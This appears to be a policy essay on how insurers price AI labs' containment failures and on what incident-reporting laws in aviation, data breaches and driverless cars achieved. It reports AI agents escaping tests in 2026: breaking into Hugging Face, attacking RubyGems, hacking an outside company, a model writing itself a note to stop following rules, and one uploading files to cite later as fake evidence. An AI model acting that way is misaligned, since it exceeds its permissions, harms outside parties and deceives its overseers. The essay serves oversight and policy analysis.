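A lab that stays silent until others break the news can expect some of them to assume the worst. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, wrote that OpenAI seemed to have known about the German wiki for "many months" before the news came out. Reuters' sources had said weeks, and the agents had made their first successful edit less than four months before the news.

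### Disclosure as publicity

Some critics suspected that the disclosures were also advertisements. If so, the labs had less to lose by making them. harmoniousdiscourse also describes a more technical version of the complaint, that talk of models "going rogue" makes a familiar engineering problem sound mysterious and draws attention away from the company that failed to contain its test. Researchers have known for years that AI systems may pursue the literal goal of a task by any available route. Moody also calls the word "rogue" clickbait that hides the important issues.

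The suspicion fits the first announcements better than what followed. A rival lab that wants to fix its own tests needs to know what went wrong, which records exposed it and which warnings people missed. OpenAI's August report listed missed warnings, which a marketing department would not have chosen to publish. *AI Guardrails Are the New Black* (Hunter, 2026) describes how OpenAI had disclosed six more episodes in a single report by the end of September. In one, a research model wrote itself a note to stop following the rules. In another, a model uploaded files to the internet so that it could later cite them as evidence, which reflects badly on a product that people use to look things up.

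If spectacular breakouts still get more publicity than dull mistakes, rival labs may not hear about the mistakes, which are more useful to know about because they are easy to repeat and easy to correct. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) writes that labs moved quickly to lock down their systems after the summer, but their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up. A lab that has fixed every fault its rivals have described may therefore still have others that no lab has noticed.

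## How insurers price and exclude a risk without incident data

An insurer knows no more about a lab's past containment failures than a customer does, but it has to price the risk or turn the business away. In 2026, most insurers instead kept selling policies written before agents were a concern, without pricing in the risk, while many asked regulators for permission to exclude AI later.

### How a premium is built

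Insurers start from the expected loss, which is how often a loss happens multiplied by its average cost. If a certain kind of warehouse burns down once every 200 years and a fire costs $4 million, the expected loss is $20,000 a year. Actuaries call a premium of exactly that amount fair. Insurers charge more than this to cover running costs and profit. They also add a margin in case their estimates are wrong, and another in case many policies suffer losses at once.

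That last margin can be much larger than the expected loss. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss. It expects to pay out $10 million a year, and if the losses are independent, it will almost never pay more than $20 million. But suppose all 1,000 customers rely on the same AI model, and a fault hits all of them or none. The insurer still expects to pay $10 million a year, but it now has a 1% chance each year of owing $1 billion. If investors want 5% a year for putting $1 billion at risk, each policy has to cost about $60,000 instead of a little over $10,000.

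AI looks more like the second case. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI cover.) Incident reports would help insurers estimate how often losses happen and what they cost, but would not make the losses independent. At best they would reveal some of the shared weaknesses, such as the test contractor that OpenAI and Anthropic had in common.

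Insurers often judge a new risk against nine criteria that an actuary at Swiss Re set out in 1982. In October 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, found that generative AI failed three of them, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Two of these concern the size of the largest possible loss and the insurer's lack of information about its customer. CSIS gives the third as loss frequency in one passage and average loss in another. Either way, insurers lack at least one of the two numbers they need to calculate even a premium that only covers expected losses.

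### Three risks that need different policies

If an AI agent breaks into a hotel chain's booking system during a test, two kinds of insurance may have to pay. News stories about "AI insurance" tend to group these with a third kind, which covers something else.

- A lab's liability to others: the hotel chain sues the lab whose agent broke in, and the lab claims on its liability policy.
- A victim's own losses: the hotel chain claims on its cyber policy for cleaning up its systems and for lost bookings.
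- An ordinary business's liability for the AI it uses: the chain's own chatbot promises a guest a refund that does not exist, and the guest sues the chain.

Most of the public data is unrelated to the two policies that a containment failure would affect. *RAND Read The Filings* (Hinton, 2026) summarises a September study by two RAND Corporation researchers of incident databases, lawsuits and insurers' regulatory filings. Of 713 public generative AI incidents, 599 involved misinformation or deepfakes. Of 249 lawsuits, 150 concerned intellectual property or how developers had trained their models. An underwriter pricing a lab's containment failures could learn almost nothing from either set.

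The average cost of a containment failure is also unclear. The known cases of 2026 cost little by insurers' standards, but there are few of them and the early accounts were unreliable. In September, CSIS wrote that OpenAI's agents had stolen nothing from Hugging Face and touched no customer data, nine days after OpenAI had acknowledged that the agents had taken private data.

### When safe and risky labs look the same

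Suppose there are two kinds of lab. The safer kind averages one incident a decade serious enough to lead to a claim, and the riskier kind averages one every two years. If the average loss is $20 million per incident, the fair annual premiums are $2 million and $10 million. An insurer that cannot tell the labs apart, and believes the two kinds are equally common, has to charge both the average, $6 million.

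The safer lab would then pay three times its expected loss. It might accept that if a big claim could ruin it or if its customers insisted on cover. But a company as rich as Anthropic can pay for a $20 million loss itself. If the safer labs leave, only the riskier ones remain, and the insurer has to charge $10 million to break even. Economists call this adverse selection, and it happens because the insurer cannot tell safer labs from riskier ones.

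A public record of incidents would gradually help insurers tell the two kinds of lab apart. If the insurer hears of every incident, and incidents are independent, one clean year raises the chance that a lab is the safer kind from 50% to 60% and lowers its fair premium from $6 million to $5.2 million. After five clean years the premium is about $3 million. But if the insurer hears of only a quarter of incidents, five years without a reported incident lower the premium only to about $5 million. The safer lab therefore has a financial interest in every lab reporting fully, because its own clean record does little to lower its premium when other labs can leave incidents unreported.

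Five years is a long time to wait, though, because a lab's record with its 2026 models may be a poor guide to its models of 2031. Trout and colleagues say the length of task that agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months, and argue that pricing models built on past losses will always lag behind. Such rapid change weakens the case for relying on incident history alone, and they recommend pricing partly on direct tests of each AI system. It is also a reason to collect near-miss reports. If each lab had ten near misses for every incident, one year of near-miss reports would distinguish the two kinds of lab as well as ten years of incident reports, provided that labs with more near misses also have more incidents.

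### What a silent year would prove

Suppose an insurer sees six labs report no incidents for a year. That did not happen in 2026, but it might in a quieter year. If each lab averages λ incidents a year, the chance that none of the six has any is e^(−6λ). This chance falls to 5% when λ is about 0.5, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 0.5 incidents per lab a year. Even with perfect reporting, a year without incidents would not rule out that all six labs were of the riskier kind.

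If labs report only a quarter of their incidents, the chance of a year with no reported incidents is e^(−1.5λ), and the upper bound on λ rises to about 2 incidents per lab. With an average loss of $20 million, the highest expected loss consistent with the evidence rises from $10 million to $40 million per lab. If labs report a tenth, the bounds are 5 incidents and $100 million. The insurer does not know what fraction labs report, so it does not know which bound to use. A cautious underwriter might price near the top of the range, but then no lab with a good record would buy coverage.

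None of these bounds holds for a lab that hides all its incidents, because the absence of reports then puts no limit on its incident rate.

### Exclusions in ordinary business policies

The most visible change in the market affects ordinary businesses. Many American liability policies use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk. In January 2026, ISO introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI (Jergler 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). The broadest removes coverage under a company's general liability policy for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) arising out of generative AI. According to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons 2026), ISO's definition of generative AI includes systems that produce code, so the exclusion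 would probably apply to many agents.

More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, CSIS reports, and by April state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. The widest wording, from W.R. Berkley, bars claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant could lose its cover just because a claimant alleges that AI was used. But a filing only gives an insurer the option to exclude. AIG said it had no current plans to use its exclusions, and RAND found no data on how many insurers had adopted the ISO exclusions.

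The exclusions would also change little for the victim of a containment failure. ISO removed coverage for digital losses from general liability policies in the 2000s and 2010s, so a hotel chain with an intruder in its booking system would already have to claim on its cyber policy. An exclusion for agentic AI might matter more. Verisk confirmed on 10 July that ISO was working on one. That confirmation came six days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion, although CSIS cites it as evidence of how the market reacted to the summer's breakouts.

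Most insurers have neither excluded AI nor agreed to cover it. RAND found that this silent group was the largest, and Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents lies in such silent cover, which nobody has priced. A customer who claims under such a policy may be paid, but there is a good chance of a dispute. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) finds much of this exposure in older policies where AI was the instrument of a loss but not its legal cause. Insurers can also reduce cover without adding an obvious exclusion. The law firm Fenwick warns policyholders that insurers are narrowing definitions and rewriting basic forms, separately for each type of policy, until no single policy covers the whole risk.

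Businesses cannot easily recover the loss from the lab. According to CSIS, OpenAI's standard terms cap its total liability to a business customer at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. OpenAI and several rivals cover customers against intellectual property claims, but not against claims over cyberattacks or an agent's independent actions.

### Cyber policies after the summer

Cyber insurers had promised to pay for attacks and now had to decide whether a runaway agent was an attacker. Rooprai and Saini (2026) reported for Reuters on 27 August, in *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*, that MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their cyber policies and adapting the language. The article cites recent disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. CSIS dates Meta's disclosure to early August and says one of Meta's models hacked an outside company during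 a test, which fills part of the gap in Meta's public record.

A cyber policy's wording could decide whether the victim of an AI agent's attack gets paid. Most current policies pay only if the attack involved an unauthorised human or malicious code that a human deployed, according to Insurance Business' *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage*. No human directed the agents' attack on Hugging Face. The company has cyber insurance but has not made any claim public, so outsiders don't know how its insurer interprets the policy. If a lab's agent damages the lab's own systems, the lab and its insurer may have a similar dispute over whether the agent counts as a "user", which some policies may limit to employees and contractors.

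Disputes over whether an exclusion applies can last for years. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to losses of about $1.4 billion, and they settled in January 2024. Insurers seem keen to avoid similar disputes. Insurance Age's *Beazley addresses rise in AI-related cyber threats with new endorsement* (2026) reports that on 18 September Beazley launched a "clarifying endorsement", an amendment to its cyber policy meant to tell clients how it treats AI-related attacks.

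Insurers can fix a definition without incident data. But even with perfect wording, a victim's insurer would need to know who caused the loss to use its usual option of trying to recover what it paid. In the four months before anyone linked the RubyGems attack to OpenAI, an insurer would have had nobody to pursue.

### Specialist policies and the labs' own cover

A few insurers sell policies written for AI. Munich Re's aiSure, on the market since 2018, pays when a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level. Armilla sells up to $25 million of cover for problems such as underperformance and invented answers, and AIUC sells up to $50 million. AIUC requires customers to be certified against its own safety standard, with outside evaluations every quarter, so it does not rely entirely on what they report about themselves. These evaluations assess the agents a customer deploys, so they would not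 show whether the lab that built the underlying model had lost control of another model during a test.

Much less is known about the labs' own insurance. According to CSIS, the Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon. The public does not know whether this cover would pay for a break-in by an agent under test. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. Both companies have reportedly considered setting up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent. A captive can make financial sense, but it lets a lab insure itself without having to be examined by an outside underwriter, unless the captive buys protection from other insurers.

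### The reasons insurers give

Whether insurers would behave differently if labs had to report their incidents depends on why insurers are holding back. The table draws on accounts by CSIS, Lyons, and Rooprai and Saini.

| What the market has done | Reason given | How much incident reports from labs would help |
|---|---|---|
| ISO's exclusions for generative AI | Losses can multiply quickly, and there is little loss history | Partly, by supplying history |
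| AIG's request for the right to exclude | Claims will probably increase over time | Partly, by showing the trend |
| Low limits for labs | One mistake by a provider could cause thousands of losses (Aon) | Little |
| Review of cyber wording | It is unclear whether an agent is an attacker and who is liable | Little |
| Difficulty pricing restricted models | Underwriters cannot examine what the models can do (Gallagher Re) | Partly, since incidents reveal abilities |

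CSIS also emphasizes lawsuits. The cumulative number of American suits over generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. RAND found that most such suits concern intellectual property or training, so better reporting of containment failures would not have changed that growth much either.

Missing data is still part of the problem. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London market in mid-2025 and found that most of their answers rested on opinion, not data. But the executives and brokers who have explained why so little cover is available to labs mostly cite correlated loss. So a reporting law would probably improve the accuracy of prices more than it would increase the amount of cover labs could buy.

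### Whether insurers could simply ask

One objection to a reporting law is that insurers could get incident data without legislation by refusing to sell a policy until the customer hands it over. This objection is strongest for frontier labs. There are few of them, each wants hundreds of millions of dollars of cover, and insurers have little cover to sell, so insurers can afford to send in engineers and can insist on seeing the logs.

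Insurers usually rely on an application form, in which a company answers questions about its past incidents and its precautions, and set the price based on the answers. If an important answer turns out to be false, the insurer may be able to rescind the policy, which means cancelling it as though it had never existed. In 2022 the American insurer Travelers asked a federal court in Illinois to let it rescind a cyber policy held by International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer. The company had stated that it used multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity besides a password, to protect privileged access. After a ransomware attack, Travelers concluded that the company had used it only on its firewall. The company agreed to the rescission within two months, so the court never ruled on the disputed facts.

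UK law requires a business to disclose more than its answers to the questions on the form. Under the Insurance Act 2015, it must make a "fair presentation" of the risk before it buys a policy. This means disclosing everything it knows, or ought to know, that would influence a careful insurer's decision, or at least enough to alert the insurer that it should ask more. What the business ought to know includes anything a reasonable search of the information available to it would have revealed. If the business breaches this duty deliberately or recklessly, the insurer can refuse all claims and keep the premium. For an honest mistake, the remedy depends on what the insurer would have done had it known. For example, an insurer that would have charged twice as much can pay half the claim.

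Once a policy is in force, it usually requires the customer to notify the insurer of claims, and often of events likely to lead to one. These rules amount to a private reporting duty, with a penalty that could far exceed California's $1 million fine. A lab with $300 million of cover that concealed a serious break-in could lose all of that cover.

The penalty works only if the lab knew about the break-in. In June 2026 Anthropic could truthfully have told an insurer that it was not aware of any break-in by its models. The British rule on reasonable searches narrows this gap. Few people would have expected a lab to search its old test runs before July, but a lab that refused to do so now would struggle to argue that such a search was unreasonable. But a lab can still search and miss a case, as Anthropic did in July.

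A form that covers only known incidents also gives a company a reason not to learn of any. A company's confidence is no substitute for knowledge either. *The Most Confident Firms Reported The Most AI Agent Incidents* (Hinton, 2026) covers a survey, sponsored by the security company RSA, of 2,551 security and technology leaders. Of those who were extremely confident that they could find every AI agent in their organisation, 49% reported an incident involving an agent, compared with 17% of the least confident. The confident firms may have improved their controls after earlier incidents, or they may have noticed more incidents, and an underwriter could not tell which from the form.

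In practice, insurers have not asked very hard questions. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes how cyber insurers kept to questionnaires, partly because brokers and clients resisted anything more intrusive and could take their business elsewhere. Insurers also tend to check the answers after a claim, as Travelers did, so a lab that conceals a break-in and never makes a claim may never be caught.

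Private questions yield nothing where there is no policy. An insurer that has excluded AI has no reason to ask about incidents, and a lab that pays for its own losses has no insurer asking. The hotel chain's cyber insurer can question the hotel chain, but it has no contract with the lab whose agent might break in next. When an insurer does obtain a lab's incident history, that information normally stays between the two of them. The insurer may be able to set an accurate premium for that lab, but regulators, customers and other insurers learn nothing.

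### What cyber insurers did without the data

Insurers faced a similar lack of data when the first cyber policies appeared in the late 1990s, because most victims of cyberattacks had no duty to report them. Schwarcz and Wolff explain that companies kept quiet for fear of lawsuits and damage to their reputation, so insurers could not tell how often attacks happened or what they cost. Breaches of personal data were the exception, because state laws required companies to disclose them. Most early cyber policies covered only data breaches, which Schwarcz and Wolff attribute to the data those laws produced. This is the best evidence that reporting laws can lead insurers to offer coverage, although insurers may also have concentrated on breaches because the same laws created costs that companies wanted to insure.

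Cyber insurance grew without a general duty to report incidents. Insurers built up their own claims records, and large breaches at companies such as Target and Equifax between 2013 and 2017 gave them more data. Munich Re valued the world market at nearly $15 billion in 2025. But the market took about 20 years to reach that size, and insurers sometimes mispriced the risk badly. A surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised them, and many customers' premiums doubled or tripled.

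Insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about whether AI can be insured would prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a dedicated market will develop as it did for cyber. They may well be right about ordinary businesses, which are numerous and make enough claims for insurers to learn from. But the market for frontier labs has only a handful of customers, and it might never produce enough claims before the models change.

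### The CSIS proposal for an incident database

CSIS wants the federal government to build an AI incident database at NIST with two tracks. Companies would report routine incidents voluntarily and anonymously in return for confidentiality and some protection from enforcement, as pilots do under a NASA scheme. A new law would make reporting compulsory for severe incidents in health care and critical infrastructure and shield those reports from lawsuits and public records requests. The CSIS study puts the database first among its four recommendations because it is cheap and the others would need its data. Trout and colleagues also recommend a voluntary, anonymous database at NIST and mandatory disclosure of severe AI incidents.

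The design has some weaknesses for containment failures. In the earlier example, an insurer could learn from anonymous reports that $6 million was the right pooled price, but not which lab to offer $2 million and which $10 million, so adverse selection would remain. Anonymity may also fail, because there are so few labs that a single detail could identify one. The compulsory track would have covered the break-in at Hugging Face only if the law counted an AI platform as critical infrastructure.

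Reports of containment failures would need more protection than the CSIS study suggests, because a detailed account of how an agent left a sandbox might help an attacker a good deal. CSIS considers AI incidents safer to share than cyber incidents, but its example is a chatbot that invented a medical code, and an attacker gains nothing from learning about that.

CSIS would rely on licensed verification organisations to tell companies apart by inspecting their AI systems for insurers and regulators. The nonprofit Fathom, which developed that idea, funded the study. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, objects that companies which choose and pay their own verifiers will shop for a lenient one, as banks did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS answers that states would license the verifiers and forbid their staff to own shares in the companies they inspect. Those rules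 would help, but the verifier would still depend on its client for the next contract.

### The nuclear model

Another approach is to require labs to buy insurance. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout proposes treating frontier developers somewhat like the owners of nuclear power stations. The developer alone, not its suppliers or customers, would be liable for harm from a "critical AI occurrence", even if it had not been careless. The law would cap this liability and require the developer to insure against it. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* likewise recommends compulsory insurance for some uses of AI, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for compulsory insurance modelled on the nuclear industry's.

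The American system of nuclear liability insurance dates from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress passed after private insurers declined to cover nuclear power on their own. Each operator buys private insurance. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all the operators contribute to a second layer afterward, and the federal government backs both layers. According to CSIS, Trout and colleagues outline an AI equivalent with a private layer of about $500 million and a shared industry layer in the low tens of billions.

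Compulsory insurance would keep the safer lab in the pool, so in the example both labs would pay $6 million. But the safer lab would subsidise the riskier one by $4 million a year, and neither would save money by becoming safer, unless the insurer could also see their incidents. The shared layer might help reveal those incidents, because a lab that had to contribute to the cost of a rival's catastrophe would have a strong reason to demand to know about the rival's close calls.

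The proposal targets catastrophes, and the containment failures of 2026 were not catastrophic. Trout's definition also includes events that "easily could have caused" catastrophic losses, so it might cover some of these failures. Somebody would have to decide which ones, and California's argument over whether the Hugging Face breach showed a materially increased catastrophic risk suggests how hard that would be.

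CSIS also doubts the analogy because the United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors in known places under one regulator, whereas businesses have built AI models into millions of processes. This objection is stronger for product faults than for containment failures during tests. Those failures happen at a few identifiable companies and their contractors, though an escaped agent can still cause damage anywhere.

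Trout expects insurers with that much at stake to model the causes of accidents, monitor developers, advise them on prevention and even lobby for stricter regulation. Schwarcz and Wolff are sceptical, because cyber insurers had similar incentives and did little of this. Cyber insurers mostly set premiums by a company's revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security saved little on premiums. They also had poor evidence about which precautions worked. The lawyers they supplied to run investigations sometimes did not want the findings written down, in case they came up in court. An AI lab insured on similar terms could become less candid about its containment failures.

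As an older example in favor of insurance, Trout and colleagues point out that injury rates in American workplaces halved between 1926 and 1945, when insurers were sending inspectors and engineers into factories. It is hard to tell how much the insurers contributed, because machinery was also improving and the law had already made employers' liability clear and their insurance compulsory. Inspecting half a dozen labs should at least be easier than inspecting thousands of ordinary businesses. Since joining AIUC, Trout has continued to make the case for insurance in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), and discloses that the research behind that article predates the job.

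Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have governments collect the data than wait for insurers to do it. In October 2025 they praised California for choosing reporting and transparency over liability, arguing that reports could help insurers and governments measure the risks. More than a year later, California has published no incident data that an insurer could use.

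## What mandatory reporting changed in aviation, data security and driverless cars

Companies in other industries have also known about failures that they had no duty to report. Aviation has required reporting the longest, and data security has the best measurements of what a reporting law achieves. Driverless cars are the closest parallel to AI because the American reporting rule covers prototypes that companies are still testing.

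### Aviation

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain while descending through cloud towards Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board (Werfelman, 2024). According to NASA's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996), investigators found that the crew had descended too early because the approach chart showed the altitude limits poorly and air traffic control used confusing terms. They also found that a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach six weeks earlier.

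After the near miss, United's pilots reported the ambiguous chart through an anonymous programme that the airline had recently started. United warned its other pilots, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, also heard about the problem. But there was no accepted way to quickly warn everyone else who flew into Dulles. A duty to tell the regulator would not have saved Flight 514 by itself, because the regulator already knew. Somebody also had to be responsible for reading such reports and passing on the warnings.

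American aviation now has three layers of reporting, though only the third came from this crash. The first requires an aircraft's operator to notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) immediately of any accident that causes death, serious injury or substantial damage. It also covers some dangerous events even if nobody is hurt, such as a fire in flight or a flight control failure.

The second layer is independent investigation by the NTSB, which finds out what happened but has no regulatory powers. Wei and Heim report that the agency lets outside experts and interested parties take part, and that companies are more willing to cooperate because they gain access to the information.

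The third layer is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which collects confidential reports of near misses and other hazards. The FAA announced it in May 1975 and agreed that August to let NASA run it, because NASA was neutral and the industry respected it. NASA receives the reports and removes the names, while the FAA pays for the system and offers some immunity to people who file reports. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it promptly can usually avoid a penalty, but the immunity does not cover accidents or crimes.

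Aviation's voluntary reporting depends on compulsory rules. Immunity is valuable to a pilot only because the FAA could otherwise punish the mistake, and an airline can't use a confidential report to conceal a crash. If an AI lab has no clear duty to report a containment failure, a promise not to penalise it for reporting is worth much less, though protection from lawsuits might still appeal to it.

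By its twentieth anniversary in 1996, ASRS had handled more than 338,000 reports without revealing any reporter's identity, and had issued more than 2,500 alerts. That is about one alert for every 135 reports, so most of the work is reading reports that lead to no alert. The total number of reports has since passed two million.

NASA wrote that the system had "without any doubt" saved lives. This is probably true, but a count of reports can't show how many lives it saved. Werfelman notes that the crash also prompted calls for cockpit systems that warn of approaching terrain and for changes in how controllers talk to pilots, and the effects of these measures are hard to separate from those of ASRS. The evidence on how complete aviation reporting can be is better. One study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that the FAA's systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft.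 Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed.

The same idea did not work on the railways, even with a trusted recipient. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar programme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 American railroad companies joined. Some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Pilots can report to ASRS whether or not their airline approves, whereas the rail programme needed each company to sign up.

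### Data security

Before 2003, an American company that lost its customers' personal data usually had no duty to tell them. In April 2002, an intruder got into a California state computer centre and reached the payroll records of about 265,000 state employees, including legislators. The employees did not hear about it for weeks. Later that year, the legislature passed a notification law, which took effect in July 2003.

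California required notification when someone acquired personal information, such as a name together with a driving licence number, without authorisation. The duty applied even if nobody could show that a thief had used the information. Most other states followed after February 2005, when the data broker ChoicePoint notified Californians of a breach, as their law required, and then came under pressure to tell affected people in other states. Eight more states had notification laws in force by the end of 2005, and another 19 by the end of 2006.

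Because states adopted the laws at different times, researchers could compare them. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, used complaints of identity theft that victims had made to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. They divided the period into 16 half-years, which gave them 800 observations across the 50 states. In simplified form, their main equation was:

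log(identity thefts) = β × law + controls + state effect + period effect

The variable "law" is 1 if a state has a notification law in that half-year and 0 otherwise. The state effect removes lasting differences between states, and the period effect removes national trends. The controls include income, unemployment, population and other kinds of fraud. After these adjustments, β is roughly the percentage change in identity theft associated with having a law. The published estimate was a fall of 6.1%.

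The estimate that these laws cut identity theft by 6.1% is less certain than it looks. The first version of the study, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2008), used data only up to 2006 and found no statistically significant effect. A later draft, with data to 2009, estimated a fall of 5.7% (95% confidence interval 1.7% to 9.8%). The complaints also covered every kind of identity theft, including theft from stolen wallets and post. If at most 35% of known thefts came from company breaches, according to the published paper, a 6.1% overall fall would mean the laws prevented about a sixth of the thefts they could have affected.

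A sixth is a large effect, given how few people acted on the warnings. Fewer than one in ten of the 163,000 people in the ChoicePoint breach used the free credit monitoring they were offered. Companies may have improved their security to avoid sending warnings, or the true effect may be nearer the bottom of the range.

Romanosky and colleagues judged the effect of each law from complaints that victims made to the government, independently of the companies that had lost their data. Comparing the number of breaches before and after each law would have been misleading, because a breach is counted only when somebody discloses it. A law that works therefore raises the count at first and makes the problem look worse.

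### Which breach rules worked

The details of a data breach law seem to matter more than whether a state has one. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) compared each state that adopted a particular provision with a mix of other states weighted to resemble it before the change. A basic duty to notify customers reduced identity theft reports by about 3–5%. Requiring companies to notify a state regulator as well reduced them by about 10%.

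Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data from disclosure, and Wei and Heim explain that companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the key. Closing that loophole reduced reports of identity theft by about 10%, according to Kesari. But when states made companies disclose breaches the companies considered low-risk, reports of identity theft rose by about 5%, possibly because people who receive too many warnings start to ignore them. A regulator can sort through trivial reports more easily than the public can, so this is a stronger argument against sending every report to the public than against a broad duty to report to a regulator.

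Romanosky and colleagues had found that stricter laws worked no better than weaker ones, but their definition of strictness may explain why their results differ from Kesari's. They counted a law as strict if it had a low threshold for disclosure, covered all kinds of organisation and let individuals sue, but did not count notice to a regulator, the provision that mattered most in Kesari's results. Kesari also found that a right to sue had only a small effect and that requiring disclosure of low-risk breaches was harmful, so a measure that combined such provisions could easily show no effect.

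The debate continues. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) calls the question of whether the laws are effective "far from settled".

Many breaches also stayed hidden. *Estimating the size of the iceberg from its tip* (Bisogni, Asghari and van Eeten, 2017) modelled the number of publicly known breaches in each state and industry in 2014 and 2015. Other things being equal, states whose attorneys general published the notices had 43% more known breaches. States that let a company stay silent if it judged that harm was unlikely had 21% fewer. Neither a cap on fines nor a right for customers to sue made a significant difference.

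Bisogni and colleagues estimated that 1,264 breaches would have become public in 2015, rather than 781, if every state had removed the harm exemption, published its notices and required companies to tell credit agencies. They made the debatable assumption that companies in the same industry are equally likely to suffer a breach wherever they are. Their estimate also leaves out breaches that companies never detected or illegally concealed, so it is likely to be too low.

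Like the weaker breach laws, California's AI law lets the lab decide whether an event meets the definition and has the state keep the reports confidential.

### Driverless cars

Until 2021, no federal rule required companies to report each crash of a car that was driving itself. On 29 June that year, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, ordered named manufacturers and operators to start doing so. An existing law let NHTSA order any person to file reports, so it did not need a new one. In its *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), the agency argues that the search for safety defects "should not wait for injuries or deaths to occur".

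The order defined a crash as a physical impact with another road user or with property that caused, or allegedly caused, any damage, injury or death. Companies had to report the more serious crashes within one day and other crashes of fully automated cars monthly. The duty covered prototypes on public roads as well as cars on sale, and most of the information became public. Companies could ask to keep only three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash.

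The order also addressed companies that might delay reporting by saying they were still investigating. A company has "notice" of a crash as soon as it receives information about one from any source, including a lawsuit or a news story, even if it has not verified the facts. OpenAI had filed no formal report on RubyGems with the EU by mid-September, while it was disputing what its agents had done. Under a definition like NHTSA's, the researchers' allegation would have been enough to start the reporting period.

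NHTSA has since relaxed the order. According to its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), companies now have five days to report serious crashes and need not report some minor ones, such as when another vehicle hits a driverless car and does less than $1,000 of damage. The agency declined to require reports of near misses because of the extra work. It estimates that the remaining duties take the whole industry 19,208 hours a year, roughly the work of ten full-time employees.

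One of the duties it dropped required companies to file a report every month, even if they had no crashes. Such a report takes little effort, but somebody has to check the records before filing it, and the company can't later say that it overlooked the question. Without that duty, a company that files nothing may have had no crashes or may have failed to report them.

### The Cruise case

The order's most important test involved Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked but ran over her. The car stopped, failed to detect that she was underneath, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

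Cruise met NHTSA officials by video the next morning. According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, a 2024 press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office in San Francisco, Cruise employees did not mention the dragging when they summarized the crash. They tried to show a video of the crash, but the part with the dragging did not play because of technical problems. That afternoon the company filed its one-day report, which also left out the dragging. It gave NHTSA a copy of the full video the same day but did not correct the report.

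A second report, on 11 October, also omitted the dragging, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*. Cruise first described it in a report on 3 November, a month after the crash. NHTSA concluded that Cruise had known about the dragging when it filed the first two reports.

Another driver had caused the first collision, but Cruise was responsible for its own reports. In September 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million civil penalty and to accept at least two years of additional reporting. In November it admitted providing a false record and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Prosecutors deferred the criminal charge for three years on condition that Cruise cooperated and set up a compliance programme. When Cruise reviewed its earlier reports, it found four others that needed more detail.

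The fines were small for a subsidiary of General Motors. Losing its permission to operate hurt Cruise much more. California's motor vehicle department revoked its driverless licence, and the company suspended driverless trips nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars (Fortune, 2024). The state acted because it considered the cars a danger to the public, so the omission doesn't fully explain these losses. California has no comparable licence to revoke from an AI lab.

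The case shows how a detailed reporting form can make concealment punishable. The order required a written description of events before, during and after the crash, so a report that left out the dragging was incomplete. California's AI law requires only a short description of the incident, so a lab could leave out a lot without clearly breaking the law.

### Comparing driverless operators

Regulators have made more use of the crash reports than insurers have. NHTSA says it has reviewed thousands of them and that those on driver-assistance systems have informed numerous investigations. But it describes the order as an early-warning mechanism, not as a way to compare companies on equal terms. A company with ten crashes in ten million miles has a lower crash rate than one with five crashes in a million, but it would look worse if only crashes were counted. NHTSA also found that companies sometimes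 misreported driver-assistance systems as fully automated ones, and vice versa.

In 2024 the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, Google's sister company, studied liability claims from about 25 million miles of driverless travel. They found roughly 90% fewer claims for injury and property damage than human drivers would have produced over the same distance. Waymo's involvement is a reason for some caution, but people file claims whether or not the operator wants them to. No insurer appears to have published a similar comparison between rival driverless operators.

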